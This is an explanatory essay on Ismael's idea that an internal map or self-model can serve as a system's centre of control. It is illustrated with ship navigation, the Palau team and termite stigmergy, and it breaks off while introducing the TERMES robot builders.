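# Internal maps and self-models as centres of control in distributed systems

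## What it means for a map to control a system

In a distributed system, each part has only a fraction of the information that bears on what the whole does. Ship crews, insect colonies, companies and brains are all examples, and all of them can act as a unit, as when a ship holds its course or a colony builds a mound. Research on colonies and crowds has shown that parts following simple local rules can produce a great deal of order on their own. This has led scientists to doubt that such systems have the kind of commander people tend to look for, such as a captain, a chief executive or a self behind the eyes. The philosopher Jenann Ismael argued that in some systems a map is in charge instead.

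Ismael developed the idea in response to Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind who compared the mind to a termite colony, which looks centrally directed but is not, and concluded that the self is a useful fiction. In *Saving the Baby*, Ismael (2006) agrees that no inner person sits in the brain receiving reports and giving orders, but denies that the system therefore lacks a centre. If a system steers by a map that shows both its surroundings and the system itself, then information comes together on the map and commands come from it, so the map is a real centre of control. *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* (Ismael, 2010) extends the argument from minds to complex systems in general.

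"Centre" here means a place in a system's organisation, which need not be a single physical location. Ismael writes that the map can lie on a table, sit in a database or be spread across a whole machine, as long as it is connected in the right way to the parts that gather information and the parts that move.

### Maps, dots and models

A map, in the sense used here, is a representation of the surroundings that does not depend on where its user is. The floor plan that a visitor uses to find the pharmacy in a large hospital is a map in this sense. Much useful information does depend on the user's location. *Responses to Symposiasts* (Ismael, 2011) gives the example of someone in Tucson who can say truly that the Grand Canyon is 350 miles away, while someone in Sydney can say truly that it is over 8,000 miles away. Each distance goes out of date as soon as the speaker travels, so a map gives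 the canyon's latitude and longitude instead.

To reach the pharmacy, the visitor needs self-location as well as the plan. She must be able to mark her present position (or, more broadly, her present state) on the map, and the red dot labelled "you are here" does this for her. In *Abusing One's Position*, a commentary on Ismael's book *The Situated Self*, Price (2012) recalls a couple at a large American airport who saw the red dot in the key beside the map, took it for their own position, and decided that they were off the map. Their map was presumably accurate, but it was useless to them. Price draws a general point from Ismael's work, that anyone who moves around needs both a viewpoint-neutral map and a separate way to keep track of their own place on it. Such a map doesn't single out any place as the user's own, so the user has no reason to turn left until something else does.

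A self-model is a map that includes a representation of the system itself. The representation can be as simple as a dot, or it can include a heading, a fuel level or a personal history. Ismael (2011), in *Précis of The Situated Self*, says that a self-modelling system treats its own situation as "a free parameter". The map's layout stays fixed while the value for that situation changes. Rupert (2007), in *The Situated Self*, a review of Ismael's book, objects that matching one point on the map to a point in the world gives a traveller little guidance unless she can also convert distances on the map into distances in the world. She also needs to know how the map is oriented.

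A world model is a looser notion that people often confuse with a self-model. It is any internal structure that predicts how a system's surroundings change, whether or not it also represents the system itself. The visitor who has learned that the lift takes a minute to arrive and that the pharmacy queue grows at noon has a world model. A computer linked to a ceiling camera could learn to make the same predictions without representing itself. The plan on the wall shows the visitor's position but is not a world model, because it predicts nothing.

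### Two ways to produce order

Ismael's later paper *On Being Someone* (2014) gives her shortest definitions of self-organizing and self-governing systems. In a self-organizing system, order appears among interacting parts without centralized control. Her examples include schools of fish, traffic and free markets. A self-governing system has some pooling of information and some regulation from the top. It collects information from its parts, fits it together and uses it in a decision procedure that weighs what is good for the whole. A centrally commanded army is self-governing in this sense, unlike a loose band of rebels who each fight independently.

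The parts of a self-organizing system get some information about the whole, as the slime mould shows. When food runs short, its separate cells release a chemical called cAMP. The chemical stimulates other cells to release more, and in time a spiral pattern of concentrations forms. Each cell then moves towards the highest concentration, and the cells gather at the centre of the spiral. The pattern reflects the activity of all the cells and guides each of them.

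Ismael considers the reply that the chemical field is itself a self-model, spread through the space the cells occupy. She answers that a self-governing system goes further by collecting its information and re-representing it in a form that separates the layout of the world from the system's own position. The system can then store the information and calculate with it. In the slime mould, the concentration at a spot always acts on the cell there in the same way, and no process compares it with a goal or stores it for later use.

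A self-governing system controls itself through what Ismael calls the self-representational loop. It locates itself on its map, compares its position with a goal, chooses a course and issues commands. It then takes new readings, which partly reflect the effects of its own last move, and repeats the cycle. This loop has to run continually. A clockmaker's design determines what a clock does but plays no further part once the clock is running, so a clock is at best governed from outside.

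Even in a self-governing system, most activity never passes through the loop. Hearts beat and immune cells travel without anyone planning it. Ismael treats self-organization and self-governance as two strategies that nearly every real self-governing system mixes, and she doubts that central control could extend to every level of a system. It is therefore usually more useful to ask which of a system's behaviours pass through the loop than whether the system is self-governing.

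### The response function

All this machinery takes a lot of resources, and Ismael herself says that reflexes are often better at guiding rapid movement. The loop adds a particular kind of flexibility, which she defines using the response function, the rule that gives a system's response to each stimulus at a given moment. In symbols, *r*ₜ(*s*) is the response that the system would give at time *t* to stimulus *s*. A doorbell's response function stays the same for years. Other response functions change, but some of those changes are unrelated to circumstances, as when a part wears out or a tadpole develops on schedule. Ismael calls a response function attuned to some feature of the situation if it varies with that feature.

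Conditioning can attune a system to its environment, but only slowly, because it takes sustained pressure from the environment to replace a trained response with a new one. This lag does little harm if the relevant feature stays the same for much longer than the retraining takes. If the feature changes faster than that, the training is always out of date. The location of anything that moves freely changes this quickly, which is why Ismael thinks that adapting to location requires explicit representation. She therefore distinguishes a self-governing system, which changes its response function as soon as its situation changes, from a merely conditioned system, which changes it gradually.

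Suppose the corridors on every floor of the hospital look exactly alike. When the visitor steps out of the lift on the second floor, she faces a junction with the pharmacy to the left. Later, leaving a friend's bedside on the fourth floor, she comes to an identical junction, where left leads to a locked ward and the lift down is to the right. The stimulus is the same, but the correct response has reversed. If she tracks her floor on the plan, she turns correctly both times at the first attempt. If she has only a habit of turning left, learned from finding the pharmacy there, she ends up at the locked ward. A month of visits to the fourth floor alone would retrain her to turn right, but she would then go wrong on the second floor.

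Hauser (2021), in *Why know myself?*, expresses a similar idea as *O* = *f*(*I*, *x*₁, *x*₂, …), where *O* is the output, *I* is the sensory input and the *x*'s are further parameters inside the system. In Hauser's example, a commuter comes across a construction site on his way to work. The next morning he takes another route, although the view from his front door is exactly the same. With the *x*'s held at their present values, *f* is a function of the input alone, which is the present response function. Changing one of the *x*'s changes the response function.

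As written, the criterion looks too easy to meet. Immediate change in the response function may be necessary for self-governance, but it cannot be sufficient, because a vending machine immediately responds to the second coin differently from the first, and it has no map. The ant is a harder case. Ants can find their way home by dead reckoning, keeping a running tally of how far and in what direction they have moved from the nest. The tally changes with every step, and an ant on the same patch of sand will take different headings depending on it.

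On Hauser's account, the ant does not represent layout separately from its own position. Every parameter in a dead-reckoning system records a difference from the system's current state. He sees two drawbacks in this. First, a visitor who remembered forty places by their distance and direction from herself would have to revise forty entries with every step, whereas with a self-model she would move only one dot. Second, Hauser claims that such a system cannot, even in principle, represent how two outside things stand to each other, and that any behaviour that depends on such relations therefore requires a self-model.

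That second claim seems too strong. An animal that stored its displacements from the nest and from a feeding site could subtract one from the other, and the result would not depend on where the animal stood. But a system that does this and acts on the result has produced a small piece of map. The claim therefore holds in a weaker form: behaviour that depends on relations among outside things needs a map somewhere in the process, if only briefly. Hauser's argument is conceptual, and he lists empirical support for it as future research.

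Observing a system's behaviour from outside also will not show whether a map controls it. One has to look at how the system works inside, and preferably interfere with it. Ismael considers a behavioural test that would detect self-governance wherever a system's responses are more complex than the stimuli it receives, but concedes that the test fails because nobody has a way to measure the complexity of a stimulus without begging the question.

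### Four questions to put to any case

1. Does the system combine information from different sources in one frame?
2. Does it represent its own position separately from the layout?
3. Does it compute commands from the result?
4. Does its behaviour change when only the map changes?

The first three questions come from Ismael's texts. The fourth applies to maps the ordinary test of a cause, which is to change the supposed cause while leaving everything else alone and see whether the effect changes.

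Combining information takes more than collecting it. Ismael compares the task to that of detectives with several witnesses. If one witness heard a bang and another saw a flash, the detectives have combined the reports only when they have put both on a single timeline and recognised that they describe one event. The slime mould and the ant fail the question about position. Position need not be spatial, since it can also be a company's cash balance or a patient's stage of treatment. The question about commands excludes mere records, such as an aircraft's flight recorder, which collects readings from all over the plane but directs nothing.

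A system could meet all three criteria and still not be controlled by its map. Ismael describes a system that puts information onto a central map and deliberates to produce prescriptions for action, but the prescriptions have no effect because other subsystems move the body. In ordinary conditions, an observer could not tell this system from one that is controlled by its map. The intervention test can distinguish the two. An experimenter changes the map's content but not the surroundings, and checks whether behaviour changes with the map.

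A visitor and a nurse who has worked in the hospital for ten years would normally take the same route from the east entrance to the pharmacy. Suppose someone moves the red dot on the hospital plan, which hangs at the east entrance, to the west entrance. The visitor, who relies on the plan, now sets off the wrong way, but the nurse glances at it and still walks straight to the pharmacy.

The visitor has to go the way that would have been right from the west entrance. A change in behaviour alone is not enough, since damage to almost any component will change behaviour somehow. Her first steps are better evidence than her eventual route, because after a minute she may notice a sign and correct herself, which shows only that the map can be revised. Success on this test alone proves little about centres, since a false reading from a single thermometer will misdirect a heating system that has no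 map of anything. The other three questions still need answers.

For Ismael, a mark on an internal map counts as a red dot because of how it helps to determine movement. Rupert objects that she says too little about this role, and that her account relies on desires whose content is already settled. Moving the dot and watching what follows partly answers the first objection, because an observer can use this test to check whether the mark plays that role. The second objection remains, because nobody can say that the visitor went the wrong way without knowing that she wanted the pharmacy.

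A system with a centre of this kind can be directed through that centre. Ismael observes that to get a person to pack a suitcase, we speak to the person and leave them to coordinate their arms and fingers. An ant colony has no such centre, so anyone who wants to redirect it has to change conditions across its whole territory.

A map can control a system that doesn't have a mind in the full sense. Ismael counts missiles that navigate by onboard GPS as self-governing systems. In her replies to critics, she treats self-modelling as background to thought, and says that judgment and giving reasons also require language, culture and social life.

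## A ship that steers by a chart

Ismael's main example of a self-governing system is a ship that finds its way by a map. She counts the crew, instruments and computers as part of the ship. Dennett had suggested such a ship, half in jest, as a model of self-representation, and Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, had described how a real US Navy team navigates. Ismael's version is much simpler. She gives the crew almost no understanding, so that nobody can credit an all-seeing captain if the ship holds its course.

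### One turn of the loop

Navigation on the idealised ship runs in cycles. Some crew members take sightings and read instruments, and others convert the readings into coordinates. Ismael supposes that a computer stores a map of the surrounding waters and displays it on a screen in the main cabin. The computer uses the coordinates to place a small model of the ship on this map. The model has enough structure to show heading as well as position, and it can represent other properties of the ship that matter to navigation.

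An officer, a team of officers or the computer then compares the model's position with a destination, plots several routes and chooses one. The crew receives an order about direction and speed, sets the sails and rudder to match, and then takes new sightings. Sometimes these give a reason to change the destination as well as the course.

Ismael calls the process a loop because the orders from one round affect the readings in the next. If a ship heading for a lighthouse turns left, the lighthouse is then to its right, and the next sighting reflects that change along with any effects of wind and tide.

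Each member of the crew follows a script that covers one piece of equipment, one calculation or one message. Ismael compares them to cellular automata, the units of a simple computer model, which change state by a fixed rule based only on their immediate surroundings. The helmsman recognises the words of an order and turns the wheel, without needing to know where the ship is or where it is going. Even the officers have no plan of the whole, and they only partly understand the tools and procedures they use together.

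### The same bearing, different orders

Mariners give a bearing as an angle measured clockwise from north, so 000° is north and 090° is east. Suppose a ship is making 10 knots (nautical miles an hour) and its crew fix its position every three minutes. A nautical mile is a little over 2,000 yards, so the ship covers about 20,000 yards in an hour and about 1,000 yards between fixes.

A lookout reports a lighthouse bearing 090°. The ship must be somewhere on a line running west from the lighthouse, but finding its position on that line takes a second bearing. A water tower stands 4,000 yards west and 3,000 yards north of the lighthouse. If the tower bears 000°, the ship is due south of the tower and 4,000 yards from the lighthouse. If the tower bears 315°, the ship is only 1,000 yards from the lighthouse.

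The harbour entrance lies 4,000 yards north of the lighthouse, and an anchorage lies 3,000 yards south of the entrance. The right order depends on what the chart shows.

| Bearing of lighthouse | Plotted position | Destination | Course ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 090° | 4,000 yards west of lighthouse | Harbour entrance | 045° |
| 090° | 1,000 yards west of lighthouse | Harbour entrance | 014° |
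| 090° | 4,000 yards west of lighthouse | Anchorage | 180° |

In the first and third rows the crew see the same things, but the orders differ by 135 degrees. The ship's response function has changed with its goal. Between the first two rows the tower's bearing also differs, so the total stimulus has changed. But the plotted position doesn't have to come from the present sighting. If fog hides the tower, the crew can carry the last fix forward using the ship's speed and heading, and the order will still depend on the plotted position.

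Suppose the ship starts from the first position and steers 045° for three minutes. It should end up about 700 yards north and 700 yards east of where it began, with the tower bearing 343°. But the tide has also pushed it 200 yards east, and the tower bears 338°. On the chart, the new fix falls 200 yards east of the expected point, and the course to the harbour entrance is now 043°. The bearing alone reflects the combined effect of the last order and the tide. The crew can separate the two because they can plot both the expected and observed positions on the chart.

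The intervention test is also easy to run on this ship. If someone moves the plotted position 3,000 yards east, a ship 4,000 yards from the lighthouse appears to be 1,000 yards from it, and the order changes from 045° to 014°, the correct course from the false position. An accurate fix three minutes later would expose the mistake. If every later plot had the same error, the ship would arrive 3,000 yards west of the harbour entrance.

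### Why the map counts as the centre

Calculating the 045° heading requires the bearings of the lighthouse and the tower, the coordinates of both landmarks, and the destination. The lookout has one or two of these and the helmsman has none. They are combined only on the chart, where the order is worked out. This is why Ismael calls the map the functional centre of navigation. In her most extreme version, Ismael removes the officers too and has the computer make the decision. The map is then the only place aboard where the ship's position appears.

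The screen in the cabin is for human observers. Ismael points out that the computer could hold the same information internally, in whatever form the steering machinery can use. Such a map is virtual, in that it consists of organised data and not a chart that someone could point to. It could also be distributed, with one machine holding the coastline, another the ship's position and a third the destination, provided that some process combined them before an order went out.

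This permissiveness is risky because a generous enough observer could find a virtual map in almost anything. To rule that out, an engineer looking for a hidden map should be able to find a stored value, or pattern of values, that she can change to make the ship steer the course that would be correct from a different position, whatever destination she then gives it. If no such value or pattern exists, calling the system's state a map adds nothing.

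The map shows the ship's position but can leave out much of what happens aboard, such as how the crew worked out that position or how a course order moves the rudder. According to Ismael, how much to leave out depends on how often those processes go wrong and how far the central process must be able to intervene in them. Ismael likens the corresponding stream of information in human beings to the chief executive of a vast bureaucracy that largely runs itself. The executive sets long-term goals and watches progress without knowing the details of each office's work.

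### Map and ship as coupled causes

The three-minute interval is a convenience. The crew could plot every minute or every second, and as the interval shrinks towards zero the map and the ship come to influence each other continuously. Ismael describes the result as a pair of coupled differential equations. If *S* is the state of the ship (its position, heading and speed) and *M* is the state of the map, they have the form

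d*S*/d*t* = *f*(*S*, *M*)

d*M*/d*t* = *g*(*M*, *S*)

The first equation gives the rate at which the ship's state changes, which depends partly on the map, because orders come from the map. The second gives the rate at which the map changes, which depends partly on the ship, because sightings come from the ship. Neither equation can be solved without the other. Ismael's physical model is two pendulums fixed to the same wall, where each pendulum's vibrations affect the other's swing.

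If the sightings stop, *S* drops out of the second equation. The map then updates without information from the ship and gradually diverges from the ship's actual position. If the orders no longer reach the rudder, *M* drops out of the first equation, and the map only records where the ship goes.

A clock and its maker are not coupled in this way, because the maker's present state does not appear in the clock's equation and the ticking does not affect him. Ismael draws the same contrast between a world that its creator built and then left alone and one whose creator influences the motion of every particle and is affected by it. She thinks that without continuing influence in both directions, whether we call a system self-governed or governed from outside is a matter of convenience.

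If a shipping office gives the captain a route before departure and then has no further contact with the ship, it is no more part of the system that steers than a clockmaker is part of a clock. If the office receives the ship's position every few minutes and radios back new courses, it is part of that system, even from a thousand miles away, and the centre of control would then be ashore.

"Inseparable" must mean that predicting either the ship or the map requires knowing the other, since the computer can still be unplugged. Coupling alone doesn't show that the map is in charge, because two coupled pendulums influence each other and neither steers the other. The map is the centre of control because a process compares its contents with a destination and issues orders to reduce the difference, while the hull and the rudder take no part in that comparison.

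### A real navigation team

When Hutchins began his study in 1984, he was a civilian research psychologist at a Navy laboratory in San Diego and had experience navigating racing yachts. He set out to study how individuals think at work. He writes that he saw how important it was that the thinking was spread across the team only after his first period at sea. His account centres on an amphibious helicopter transport to which he gives the pseudonym Palau.

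Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how the Palau's team brings the ship through San Diego harbour. Up to ten people repeat a cycle that usually takes three minutes. Two of them stand on opposite sides of the ship, each at a pelorus, a sighting instrument linked to the ship's gyrocompass. At a signal over the intercom, they sight three landmarks chosen beforehand and report the bearings. A recorder on the bridge writes the numbers in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter sets each bearing on a protractor-like tool called a hoey and draws a line on the chart. Another sailor measures the depth of the water. The navigator and his assistant supervise, interpret the chart and the log, and give orders to the helmsman.

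Hutchins treats all this as a single computation in which information passes through one medium after another. A line of sight becomes a number on a compass card, then a spoken word, an entry in a log, an angle on the hoey and finally a pencil line. Each step is something people do easily, such as lining up a wire with a tower or reading a scale. The plotter can see on the chart where the lines of position cross, so nobody has to solve equations to find that point.

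The three lines rarely meet at a point, and usually form a small triangle that should contain the ship. An error of one degree in the bearing of a landmark 4,000 yards away shifts its line by about 70 yards, so the plotter can tell from a large triangle that a reading is wrong. None of the bearing takers could detect this from his own number, so combining the readings gives the team new information about their accuracy.

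That check works only if the bearings are independent, which may be one reason constant consultation would not help. Hutchins simulated communities of simple neural networks to study how patterns of communication affect what a group can compute, and found that more communication is not always better.

The Palau resembles Ismael's ship in several respects. Nobody knows everything that is going on, and even an experienced navigator works mainly from the chart and the log. But the sailors understand far more than Ismael's automata do. According to a report that Hutchins co-wrote, novices begin with the simplest jobs, gathering readings, and then move through the team's jobs in the order that the information does. The man plotting a bearing has therefore usually taken bearings himself. According to AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of one of Hutchins's papers, this overlap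 in knowledge makes the work robust. Team members can see one another's work and step in to help, and the real division of labour differs greatly from the official one.

A Navy ship may also have more than one map. In a gCaptain forum thread, *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a reader who watched the procedure on US Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987 adds that a second team elsewhere on board plots the ship's position by radar at the same time. The second plot is a check on the first and a back-up if visibility fails. Moving the plotted position on the bridge chart would probably produce wrong orders for a few minutes at most, until somebody compared the two plots. The bridge chart would still count as the centre of control for those minutes, but over a longer period the centre is both plots and the procedure for reconciling them.

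Not every order comes from a position plotted on the chart. On an earlier trip, into Seattle in 1980, Hutchins counted 61 engine and helm commands in the 75 minutes between the first slowing of the engines and their shutdown. A team that fixed its position every three minutes would have made 25 fixes in that time, so there would have been more than two commands per fix. Near the dock, people presumably steer largely by looking out of the window, using the chart to guide the ship through the harbour but not for every small movement that brings it alongside.

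### When the gyrocompass failed

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) analyses an incident in which an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass while the ship was entering harbour, so the team could no longer read true bearings directly. *USCG Cable Ship Pequot*, a history of a Coast Guard vessel, describes an instrument similar to the one the team used. The observer reads a true bearing, measured from north, off a compass card that the main gyrocompass drives electrically. A plain outer ring gives only the relative bearing, measured from the ship's bow. The outer ring still works when the gyrocompass fails, but the plotter can't draw a line on the chart from a relative bearing alone.

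The team has to calculate the true directions that the gyrocompass used to supply. It can read the ship's heading from a magnetic compass, then correct for the ship's own magnetism (deviation) and for the difference between magnetic and true north (variation). Suppose the compass reads 050°, the deviation is 3° west and the variation is 12° east. The ship's true heading is 50 − 3 + 12 = 59°. A lighthouse 31° to the right of the bow then has a true bearing of 59 + 31 = 090°.

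The team needs one such result for each of three landmarks. Working through the whole sum each time takes nine additions or subtractions. If someone finds the ship's true heading first and passes it on, the total falls to five, two for the heading and one for each landmark. The arithmetic can therefore suit one division of labour better than another, and the team had to find an arrangement while the ship kept moving.

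After a rather chaotic search, the team settled into a stable arrangement. Hutchins remarks that it looked like the solution one would hope a designer would produce. Some parts came from conscious reflection, but the division of mental work arose as individuals adapted to what each took to be his own local task. Participants may have recognised the arrangement once it existed, but in Hutchins's view the organisation arrived at it before any of them did.

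So a team whose purpose was to feed a central chart reorganised itself much as a self-organising system does. The chart did not prevent this, because it shows where the ship is but not who is adding which numbers. It probably still shaped the outcome, because the team had to supply true bearings every few minutes and could not keep a way of working that failed to produce them.

The case does count against Ismael's remark, in a note, that a ship's map need not represent the activity behind the plotting but would need to "if things broke down". Things did break down in this incident, but the team recovered without any central representation of how it divided its labour. A supervisor with such a representation might have found the answer sooner or made fewer mistakes. One incident can't settle how often local adjustment succeeds, but it shows that central control over where a ship goes doesn't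 require central control over how its crew work.

### Does a chart need a reader?

A chart has no effect on a ship's course unless someone reads it. It is therefore natural to conclude that the reader is the real centre of control, and that Ismael has mistaken a tool for its user.

The objection is right that a paper map alone is not a centre of control. Ismael's claim is about a map connected to the rest of the ship, including by some procedure for reading it. But if a reader must understand the whole situation before the map can steer, the account again relies on an inner commander. Ismael avoids this by supposing that the crew respond to the form of an order without grasping its content, and that a computer does the comparison. An ordinary autopilot following a stored route works this way.

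The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket in 1995 after its satellite receiver lost its signal and went on estimating the ship's position by dead reckoning. The autopilot steered by the estimate while the ship drifted off its intended track. *On Your Watch*, an analysis of the events before the grounding, argues that automation creates new ways for errors to arise and delays their detection by the crew. For the question about readers, the accident comes close to an unplanned intervention test. The stored position differed from the real one and the ship followed the stored one, although nobody on the bridge was using it to work out each course correction. The accident was not a controlled experiment, however, and the officers' failure to check the position was part of the cause.

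In the worked example, the order stays at 045° if one competent plotter replaces another, but if the plotted position moves 3,000 yards, the order becomes 014° whoever is on duty. An incompetent plotter would also change the order, but haphazardly, whereas a change to the chart produces the course that suits the new position.

### Are the crew the real agents?

Unlike the chart, the people aboard have beliefs and reasons, and they can refuse an order. A critic could therefore say that the sailors are the only agents, and that "the ship steers for the harbour" is shorthand for what they do together.

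Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who reviewed the book alongside Keller and Bazerman, takes nearly the opposite view. He holds that thinking is a property of the navigation team aboard its ship, so it makes no sense for any one sailor to say "I compute". That goes too far, because individual sailors do have thoughts. The bearing taker has to recognise the right tower, and the plotter can infer from a large triangle that someone has misread a scale.

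A more modest reply is that the sailors are agents, but their reasons do not explain the ship's course. They explain why each sailor does his job, but not why the ship heads 045° rather than 014°, because the helmsman would have followed either order just as willingly. To explain the heading, one has to cite the plotted position and the destination. To explain why the ship is bound for this harbour, one usually has to look beyond the chart to who sent the ship.

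The chart may keep its function even when nine of the team's jobs disappear. According to *The American Practical Navigator*, a standard American manual, the navigator of a civilian vessel must often take the bearings and plot them himself, marking them straight on the chart with no one to keep a bearing book. On such a ship, though, one person sees the whole picture, and it is much less clear that the map has a better claim than the navigator to be the centre of control.

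The gyrocompass failure is the critic's strongest evidence. Ismael's automata follow fixed scripts, and a script written for a working gyrocompass doesn't include instructions for dividing up a four-part sum. The real sailors coped because they understood something of one another's work and could depart from their official roles. Hutchins describes the team members as a flexible connective tissue that keeps information moving despite disruptions. Scripted parts may be enough to steer by a map in normal conditions, but when the equipment fails, a ship seems to need parts that can adapt, as the people on the Palau did, to keep the map up to date.

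### What "you are here" refers to

Rupert objects that Ismael's account of the red dot relies on desires whose content is already settled. His example is a person in a room who wants to leave by the door. An inner mark counts as representing her location if, when the mark is at a certain spot, her body moves from that spot towards the door. But the movement makes sense only if we assume that she wants to reach the door, and an account of how inner states come to represent things cannot simply assume a desire that already represents a door.

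If the ship's position is plotted 4,000 yards west of the lighthouse and its destination 4,000 yards north of the lighthouse, the order is to steer 045°. If someone moves both marks 1,000 yards east, the order is still 045°. In open water, the ship's movements alone therefore show only where one mark lies relative to the other, not which place either mark stands for.

Sightings keep the position mark in step with the ship's real movement past real landmarks, and this link does not depend on where anyone wants to go. Once sightings have fixed what the position mark refers to, we can identify what the destination mark refers to: the place where comparing the two marks gives a difference of zero and the ship stops issuing new courses. Rupert might accept the first step, since he favours theories on which causal connections with the world fix what a representation refers to.

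The mark on the chart stands for this ship and not another because the ship's bearings come from its own instruments and its orders go to its own rudder. Hauser, in *Explicit self-representation and immunity to error through misidentification*, considers a similar case, a bat that turns sonar readings into a map. The sonar gives distances from the bat. The bat doesn't need to represent whose distances they are, because only its own senses supply them and it uses them only to guide its own movement. When it puts itself on the map, it makes explicit what was already true, so it may mistake where it is but cannot mistake whose position it is marking. The ship is less protected from this second error than the bat, because a faulty radio link could put another ship's position on its chart.

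The ship's destination is still not a desire. The owner or the Navy normally chooses it, and the ship would steer for a sandbank just as accurately. Ismael can accept this because she uses "representation" and "decision" here only in the sense in which computer scientists apply them to machines. The objection can therefore be met for a ship, but it still counts against anyone who wants to explain human desires and beliefs in the same way, because no outside authority sets people's goals.

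### Self-models that do not look like maps

Hutchins compared the Navy team with traditional navigators in Micronesia, who sail without a chart. Keller and Bazerman write that the navigator sights islands near his route against the motion of the sun and stars, projects the position of islands beyond the horizon, and imagines islands as landmarks where none exist. Hutchins argues that a single description of what is being computed fits both this tradition and the Western one, although their representations and tools differ considerably.

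Hauser proposes extending the idea of a self-model to formats that are not map-like and to states other than place and time. He keeps the basic structure, in which a model of the world contains a token whose relations to the other things in the model represent the system's own state.

A ship's fuel table can illustrate both extensions. Suppose it gives the ship's range for each amount of fuel and each speed. With 60 tonnes left, the ship can go 720 miles at 10 knots but only 320 miles at 15 knots. With 120 tonnes it can go twice as far at either speed. A clip on the edge of the table marks the row for the fuel now in the tanks. The nearest port is 500 miles away. With the clip at 60 tonnes, the order is to slow to 10 knots, and with the clip at 120 tonnes the ship can keep going at 15. The table and clip separate a fixed layout from a movable marker just as a chart does, although neither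 shows a location, and they pass the intervention test in the same way.

The first extension adds less than it seems to, because Ismael already allows the computation to run on sentences, images or patterns of activity in a network, and a map in her sense need not look like a chart. As for the second, she also includes a record of thoughts and personal history in human self-models. Hauser adds a clearer account of which part of the structure matters.

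The wider definition needs a limit, because a fuel gauge also has a fixed scale and a moving needle, and it would be odd to credit every gauge with a self-model. The gauge's scale only labels positions of the needle, whereas the table relates fuel to speed and distance, so a navigator can use it to work out what would happen if the tanks held a different amount.

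## A termite colony that builds by local rules

A termite colony builds its mound without an internal map. Its workers are a few millimetres long, yet together they raise mounds several metres tall with elaborate networks of tunnels inside. The largest exceed 8 metres, according to *Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot*. Dennett was drawn to compare colonies with minds because no termite holds the design.

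The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed in 1959 that the workers coordinate through the structure they are building. He called the process stigmergy, from the Greek words for "sign" and "work". A worker carrying a pellet of soil comes to a small bump and drops the pellet there. This makes the bump bigger, so the next worker to pass is more likely to add to it. The two workers don't have to meet or know what the bump will become.

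*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026), which applies stigmergy to blockchains, describes two forms of it. In sematectonic stigmergy, the structure itself is the stimulus, as when termites add material to a half-built column. In marker-based stigmergy, an animal leaves a separate signal, such as a chemical trail. A trail can mislead an insect in a way that a column can't, and this difference matters for whether a colony has a map.

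### What makes a termite drop a pellet

Direct evidence that termites add a "cement pheromone" to their pellets is weak, although many researchers assumed for decades that they do and that its smell prompts workers to add more pellets. Workers do recognise freshly deposited material, but they may only be responding to the general smell of the colony. The assumption was useful because workers pick pellets up as well as putting them down, and they will undo one another's work unless something distinguishes the places for each. *Emergence of intercolonial variation in termite shelter tube patterns* bases its simulation on this assumption.

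Other experiments suggested that the cue for building was height, humidity or the curvature of the surface. Their results were hard to compare because termites tend to dig and build in the same places, so a cue that seemed to prompt building might only have prompted digging or attracted termites to the spot.

In *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024) supplied loose pellets so that workers could build without digging. They had heated the pellets to 100°C for an hour to remove any chemical markers. They put a 5 cm disk of clay in a dish and kept it damp from below. They ran 16 trials with two clay pillars 6 mm high in the middle of the disk, 11 with a clay wall 6 mm high and 12 mm long there instead, and a few with neither. Most trials used 50 workers and 5 soldiers, with a camera overhead for at least a day.

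The workers collected pellets from all over the disk but dropped them mostly on the tips of the pillars and around the disk's edge. Even after a correction for where the termites spent their time, the tendency to deposit reached ten times the tendency to collect.

A pillar's tip is both its highest and its most sharply curved point. The wall separates height from curvature, because its top is level but curves most at the two ends. In 7 of the 11 wall trials the deposits concentrated at the ends, which favours curvature over height. But the edge of the disk was almost flat, and termites built there too. Facchini and colleagues noticed that water evaporates faster from the pillar tips, the wall ends and the disk's edge than from the clay around them.

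The link between curvature and evaporation comes from diffusion. Close to a damp surface, water vapour spreads by diffusion, and once conditions are steady the humidity *h* satisfies Laplace's equation, ∇²*h* = 0. Around a wet ball of radius *R*, with humidity *h*ₛ at its surface and *h*₀ far away, the solution at distance *r* from the centre is

*h*(*r*) = *h*₀ + (*h*ₛ − *h*₀)*R*/*r*

At the surface, humidity therefore falls at a rate of (*h*ₛ − *h*₀)/*R*. If the ball is saturated and the room is at 70% humidity, the rate is 30 percentage points per millimetre for a ball of radius 1 mm and 15 for one of radius 2 mm, so more sharply curved surfaces dry faster. A pillar isn't an isolated ball, but the researchers calculated that the relation still holds at the scale of a termite.

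To make the evaporation visible, they also prepared matching dishes without termites and dampened the clay with a saturated sodium bicarbonate solution, which leaves salt where water evaporates. The salt collected where termites had built most in the other dishes.

This is good evidence that termites can choose a site by a physical feature of the surface. The evidence for evaporation is less direct, because nobody varied the evaporation without changing the shape. In these trials, the effects of evaporation and curvature can be told apart only at the disk's edge, which is also where clay meets plastic. Drying out one of two identical pillars would be a more direct test.

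The termites built reliably with heated pellets, so they don't need a cement pheromone to choose their first sites, though it could still matter later. Facchini and colleagues point out that a freshly dropped pellet brings its own moisture, which an observer would find very hard to tell from an added chemical. *Heuristic rules for cooperative transport in wood ant nest maintenance*, a 2026 paper, still gives the older account that termites place nest material by smell.

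A termite may also respond to more than its present surroundings. In *Revisiting absent trails*, Ohzawa and Gunji (2026) let single workers walk for at least ten minutes in a dish with a dot of ballpoint ink, which contains components of termite trail pheromone. They then removed the paper with the dot on it. In the main test, which covered the next ten minutes, workers entered a small circle around the dot's former position 3.65 times on average, against 3.38 for workers that had never met a dot. The difference was not reliable. Between 20 and 30 minutes after the removal, the averages were 4.91 and 1.82, and several looser measures over the whole half-hour also suggested a rough memory of the area.

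This is a hint at most, because the study used 88 termites, its main result was null, and several secondary results were barely significant. If the finding holds up, a worker has some memory of places, but there would still be no process to combine it with other workers' memories.

### Robots that build to order

Termites build a workable nest, but people can't choose its design. In *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014) set out to make robots that could build a requested structure using only local sensing. Their system, TERMES, uses small climbing robots that carry foam bricks one at a time. A robot can climb or descend only one brick's height, and it can't force a brick into a gap between two others, so placing bricks in the wrong order can make a building impossible to finish.

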